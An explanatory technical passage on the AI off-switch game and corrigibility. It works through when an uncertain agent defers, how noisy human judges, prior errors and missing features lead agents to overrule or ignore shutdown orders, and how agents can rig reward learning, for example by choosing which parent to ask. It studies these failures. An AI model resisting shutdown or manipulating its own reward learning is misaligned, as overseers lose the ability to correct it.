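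Suppose the person stops the action exactly when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worth less, because free information never makes a decision worse on average, and it is worth strictly more if the agent thinks U could have either sign. The agent gains only because the person's use of the switch is evidence about U. If the agent were equally likely to be switched off whether U is high or low, for example by a lightning strike, it would gain nothing by waiting.

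If the agent's belief about U is Gaussian with a positive mean m and standard deviation τ, the gain from deferring is

τφ(m/τ) − mΦ(−m/τ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The table uses m = 1 and assumes that asking costs 0.01 of the person's time.

| Standard deviation τ | Agent's probability that U is negative | Gain from deferring | Agent's choice | Outcome if U is really −2 |
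|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Defers | The person stops it, for a loss of 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | Acts | A loss of 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Acts | A loss of 2 |

Halving the standard deviation τ cuts the gain from asking to about a twentieth, and the agent stops asking once τ falls below about 0.58. An agent with τ = 0.5 considers a U of −2 to be six standard deviations below the mean, or about a one-in-a-billion event. It therefore doesn't ask and never receives the answer that would have corrected it, even though it makes no attempt to resist the person.

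In the earlier examples with numerical rewards, an optimistic prior mean was the safer error, because the agent tried the overrated action and saw the low rewards. Here the person's decision is the only evidence. An agent that overrates an action takes it without asking and learns nothing, so it can repeat the mistake. With a pessimistic prior (m = −1, τ = 0.5), the gain from deferring is again 0.004, and the agent switches itself off. The person then misses the benefit if the action was good, but the agent does no direct harm.

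A designer cannot fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty gave the agent a stronger incentive to defer but made it worse at picking which action to propose, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

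The argument also needs a person whose decisions reflect U. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. They model mistakes with the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model, so the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), where β is again the person's consistency.

For a Gaussian belief with a positive mean, the formula leads to a simple condition. Even when asking is free, deferring beats acting only if

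β > 2m/τ².

The prior favours a value of u over −u by a factor of exp(2mu/τ²), and a press of the switch favours −u over u by a factor of exp(βu). If the prior's factor is larger, the agent still expects the action to do good even after the person says stop, so it has no reason to ask.

With m = 1, β must exceed 2 when τ = 1 and 8 when τ = 0.5. An agent with τ = 1 would therefore defer to a perfect judge but not to a person with β = 1, because it values deferring to that person at 0.875 and acting alone at 1. The condition also shows how much opposition an agent would overrule. If several people with β = 1 judged the same action independently, the agent with τ = 0.5 would still favour acting after seven of them said stop. An eighth stop judgment would bring its estimate of U to zero.

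*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, an agent without uncertainty may disable its off-switch. The condition above shows that some uncertainty may not be enough, because the amount needed depends on the person's level of consistency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also discusses whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to build priors that favour deferring. In the Gaussian case, such a prior would need a large variance relative to its mean, which brings back the drawbacks of excess uncertainty.

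### Uncertain about everything except the mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an agent's incentive to defer, even if the agent is uncertain about the reward. In the paper's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0.

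One agent in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This agent has the correct prior on θ and updates it on the person's orders. But under both values of θ, it ranks the risky action above the safe one and above shutting down, so no order can change its choice. It is uncertain about the size of U but not about its sign. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ = 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases averages to 2.5 over all cases. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the average agent does more harm than good, whatever orders the person gives.

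Carey then tries several repairs.

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The agent must obey the button. The person orders the safe action and presses the button if the agent disobeys, for an average value of 0.9. This fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works, because the faulty agent will do so.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent now accepts shutdown, but agents without the fault also seek it, so the person gains nothing.
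- **Compensation for shutting down.** The agent receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button costs the agent a little, and fails if avoiding it pays a little.

The earlier theorems assume the agent has the correct posterior, so they do not cover these examples. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same failures. One possible remedy is to give the agent a prior that is uncertain about everything that could matter, including the sign of each effect. He considers exact reasoning over so many possibilities intractable, and points out that approximations could contain errors too. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an incentive for the agent to keep it.

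### Missing features and disobedience

An agent can also be wrong about which features people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulate a person who gives an order in every round and an agent that decides whether to follow it. Each round offers ten actions with ten features. The person knows θ but sometimes gives a poor order, and the agent learns about θ from the orders.

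If the agent's model is correct, acting on the posterior mean is on average at least as good as always obeying, and better if the person makes mistakes. The agent obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. But agents whose models lacked some of the features the person cares about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient one.

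An order can look like a mistake to an agent that cannot represent the reason for it. Milli and colleagues describe three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No θ makes the middle action the single best one. If the person orders it because it is the quietest, and noise is not among the features, the agent will never prefer it. If noise is added as a feature, some values of θ would justify the order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of including too many features rather than too few.

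They also find advantages in leaving out the prior. An agent that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that best fits the orders alone, follows the first order whenever some θ makes that order best, provided the designer sets a generous limit on the size of θ. An agent that uses the posterior mean may ignore the same order because the prior outweighs it. The maximum likelihood agent also acts the same way whatever β it assumes, while an agent with a prior may not.

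This property lets the agent test its own model. In the test Milli and colleagues propose, the agent obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in their simulation). For each order, it checks whether the θ fitted to that order would lead it to choose the ordered action. If the two actions differ too often, the model probably lacks a feature, and the agent keeps obeying. In the simulation, the test improved results when the model lacked features and did no harm otherwise.

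The test catches only some errors. Carey describes an agent that mistakes two different actions for the same one. The person always orders the better of the two, and the agent predicts each order perfectly, so it passes the test. But it carries out the worse action every time. If the better action is to shut down, the agent will permanently ignore that instruction.

### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

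*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) looks for missing features in a different way. The robot treats the person's consistency β as unknown and learns it together with θ. The posterior favours a high β if some θ explains what the person did, and a low β if none does, because the person's behaviour then looks random under every hypothesis.

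They tested this with a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When people guided the arm around a laptop, a feature the robot knew about, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low under every hypothesis.

The method can mistake a missing feature for a known one when the two are correlated. From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations lowered its confidence, because not all of them avoided the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in models with more features, which can explain almost any single action. Following the advice to include extra features would therefore make it harder to detect that one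 is still missing.

In a further study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it during four tasks. Learning β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed when the robot had no feature for what they wanted, but the difference was not significant when it had the right feature. A robot with a fixed β learned things nobody had intended. For example, someone who pushes the cup towards the table may also tilt it slightly, and a fixed-β robot with a feature only for tilt would infer that the person wanted the tilt.

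With a low β, the robot learns little from the correction. This is sensible when it would otherwise learn the wrong lesson, but it could make an agent less willing to defer. In the off-switch game with m = τ = 1 and no cost of asking, the agent defers to a person with β = 3 but not to one with β = 1. If the agent cannot explain someone's choices and lowers its estimate of β from 3 to 1, it starts to act alone. The designer therefore has to specify what the agent should do when no hypothesis fits, and Milli and colleagues make it obey in that case.

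*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection to this approach. An agent may be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it still assumes that the person has one. The paper argues that widening the prior over utility functions does not address this assumption. Estimating β can indicate that all the candidate utility functions fit badly, but not whether a better one exists.

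### When the agent has learned enough

Even a good initial level of uncertainty may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an agent that has three candidate utility functions and believes people know which is correct. If no single outcome is good under all three, the agent may prefer to be shut down and let people pursue the right one. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the answer, and then act on it. An agent that expects to learn enough later may therefore resist shutdown now.

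Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's approach relies on uncertainty about preferences.

In the Gaussian example, if learning reduces τ from 1 to 0.5 while the mean stays at 1, the gain from deferring no longer makes up for the time spent asking. The agent is right to stop asking if its prior was correct. But if the prior excluded what the person really wants, further evidence makes the agent more confident in the best of its wrong hypotheses. Arbital adds that the agent would then have a reason to resist any attempt to replace its prior.

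Uncertainty doesn't solve the problem if no evidence can resolve it. The agent then can't learn which hypothesis is right from anything it observes, including a press of the switch, so it averages over its hypotheses and acts as if that average were certain.

An agent whose prior covers the truth and which models people correctly stops deferring only when deferring is no longer useful, so the objection can be seen as one about the prior. But people want an off-switch partly to protect against errors in the prior, and a switch that works only when the prior is good doesn't give that protection.

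*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent's belief in the true goal can stay below 1 after it observes a person's action, however rational the person is, if that action is also among the best under another goal. Suppose the action is the only best one under the true goal and one of two equally good best actions under a rival goal. If the agent starts with equal belief in both goals and assumes that the person picks at random between equally good actions, its belief in the true goal rises only to two thirds. If the action is the only best one under both goals, the agent's belief stays at its prior. The remaining uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer only if it expects the person to act differently under the two goals when it matters.

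Several papers from 2025 change the source of the incentive or extend the original game:

- In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses between acting and asking, and the off-switch game is a special case. The incentive to ask comes from rewards that the agent learns during the game, so it does not need built-in uncertainty about preferences.
- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a separate reward for keeping its off-switch working. It proves a guarantee for a single step that holds even when people make mistakes. It also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an agent can keep its switch working and still do harm until somebody uses it.
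- *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to the original game. The person sends a shutdown command along with information about preferences, and the agent can block its own shutdown or cause it. A safe agent should do neither.

### When the agent can influence what it learns

So far, the agent could avoid asking but could not change the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose actions affect which reward function they end up with. In its main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the answer was "banker", and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the answer was "doctor". A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the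 father "doctor" can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. Some processes are neither riggable nor uninfluenceable. The agent cannot change the reward function it expects, but it can still affect which one it ends up with. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

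Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. They defined the correct career as the one the mother would name. The standard agent was equally unsure about the two careers until it reached a parent.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward under the correct career | Reward of an uninfluenceable agent |
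|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The same learning rule is riggable in the first two rows, influenceable but not riggable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the fourth. Whether an agent can manipulate a given rule therefore depends on its prior about the world. In the second row, the agent knows what both parents would say and avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward.

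#### What a fixed prior guarantees

A Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over θ and a fixed likelihood does not behave like this. Under any policy,

the expected value of posterior(θ) = prior(θ),

where the agent takes the expectation using its own beliefs. If it gives each career a probability of 50%, an honest answer moves that to 0 or 100% with equal chances. If it threatens the mother until she says "banker", that answer is equally likely under both careers, so its belief stays at 50%. In neither case can it expect to push its belief towards the easier career.

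The guarantee requires a likelihood that accounts for the agent's effect on the answers. If the agent predicts that a threat will always produce "banker" but then updates as if the answer were honest, it can expect to reach 100% credence in "banker" by making the threat, which makes the learning process riggable.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the prior is right. Suppose a Bayesian agent on the same grid is 95% sure that banking is the correct career, but both parents would say "doctor". Taking the money immediately has an expected reward of 9.4, compared with 9.25 for asking the father first. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and its true reward is −0.1 instead of 0.7. It would ask only if it gave "doctor" a probability above 20%.

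Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For example, its goal could be whatever its designers would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written. In the grid simulation, the default was to ask the mother, which matched the definition of the correct career. The good results therefore don't show how the method performs when the designer picks the wrong default.

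They acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer must specify an uninfluenceable one rigorously in advance, even defining what counts as a parent and as asking. Fixing the prior and likelihood stops the agent from steering its own learning, but people who discover an error in them after launch cannot correct it without giving up that guarantee.
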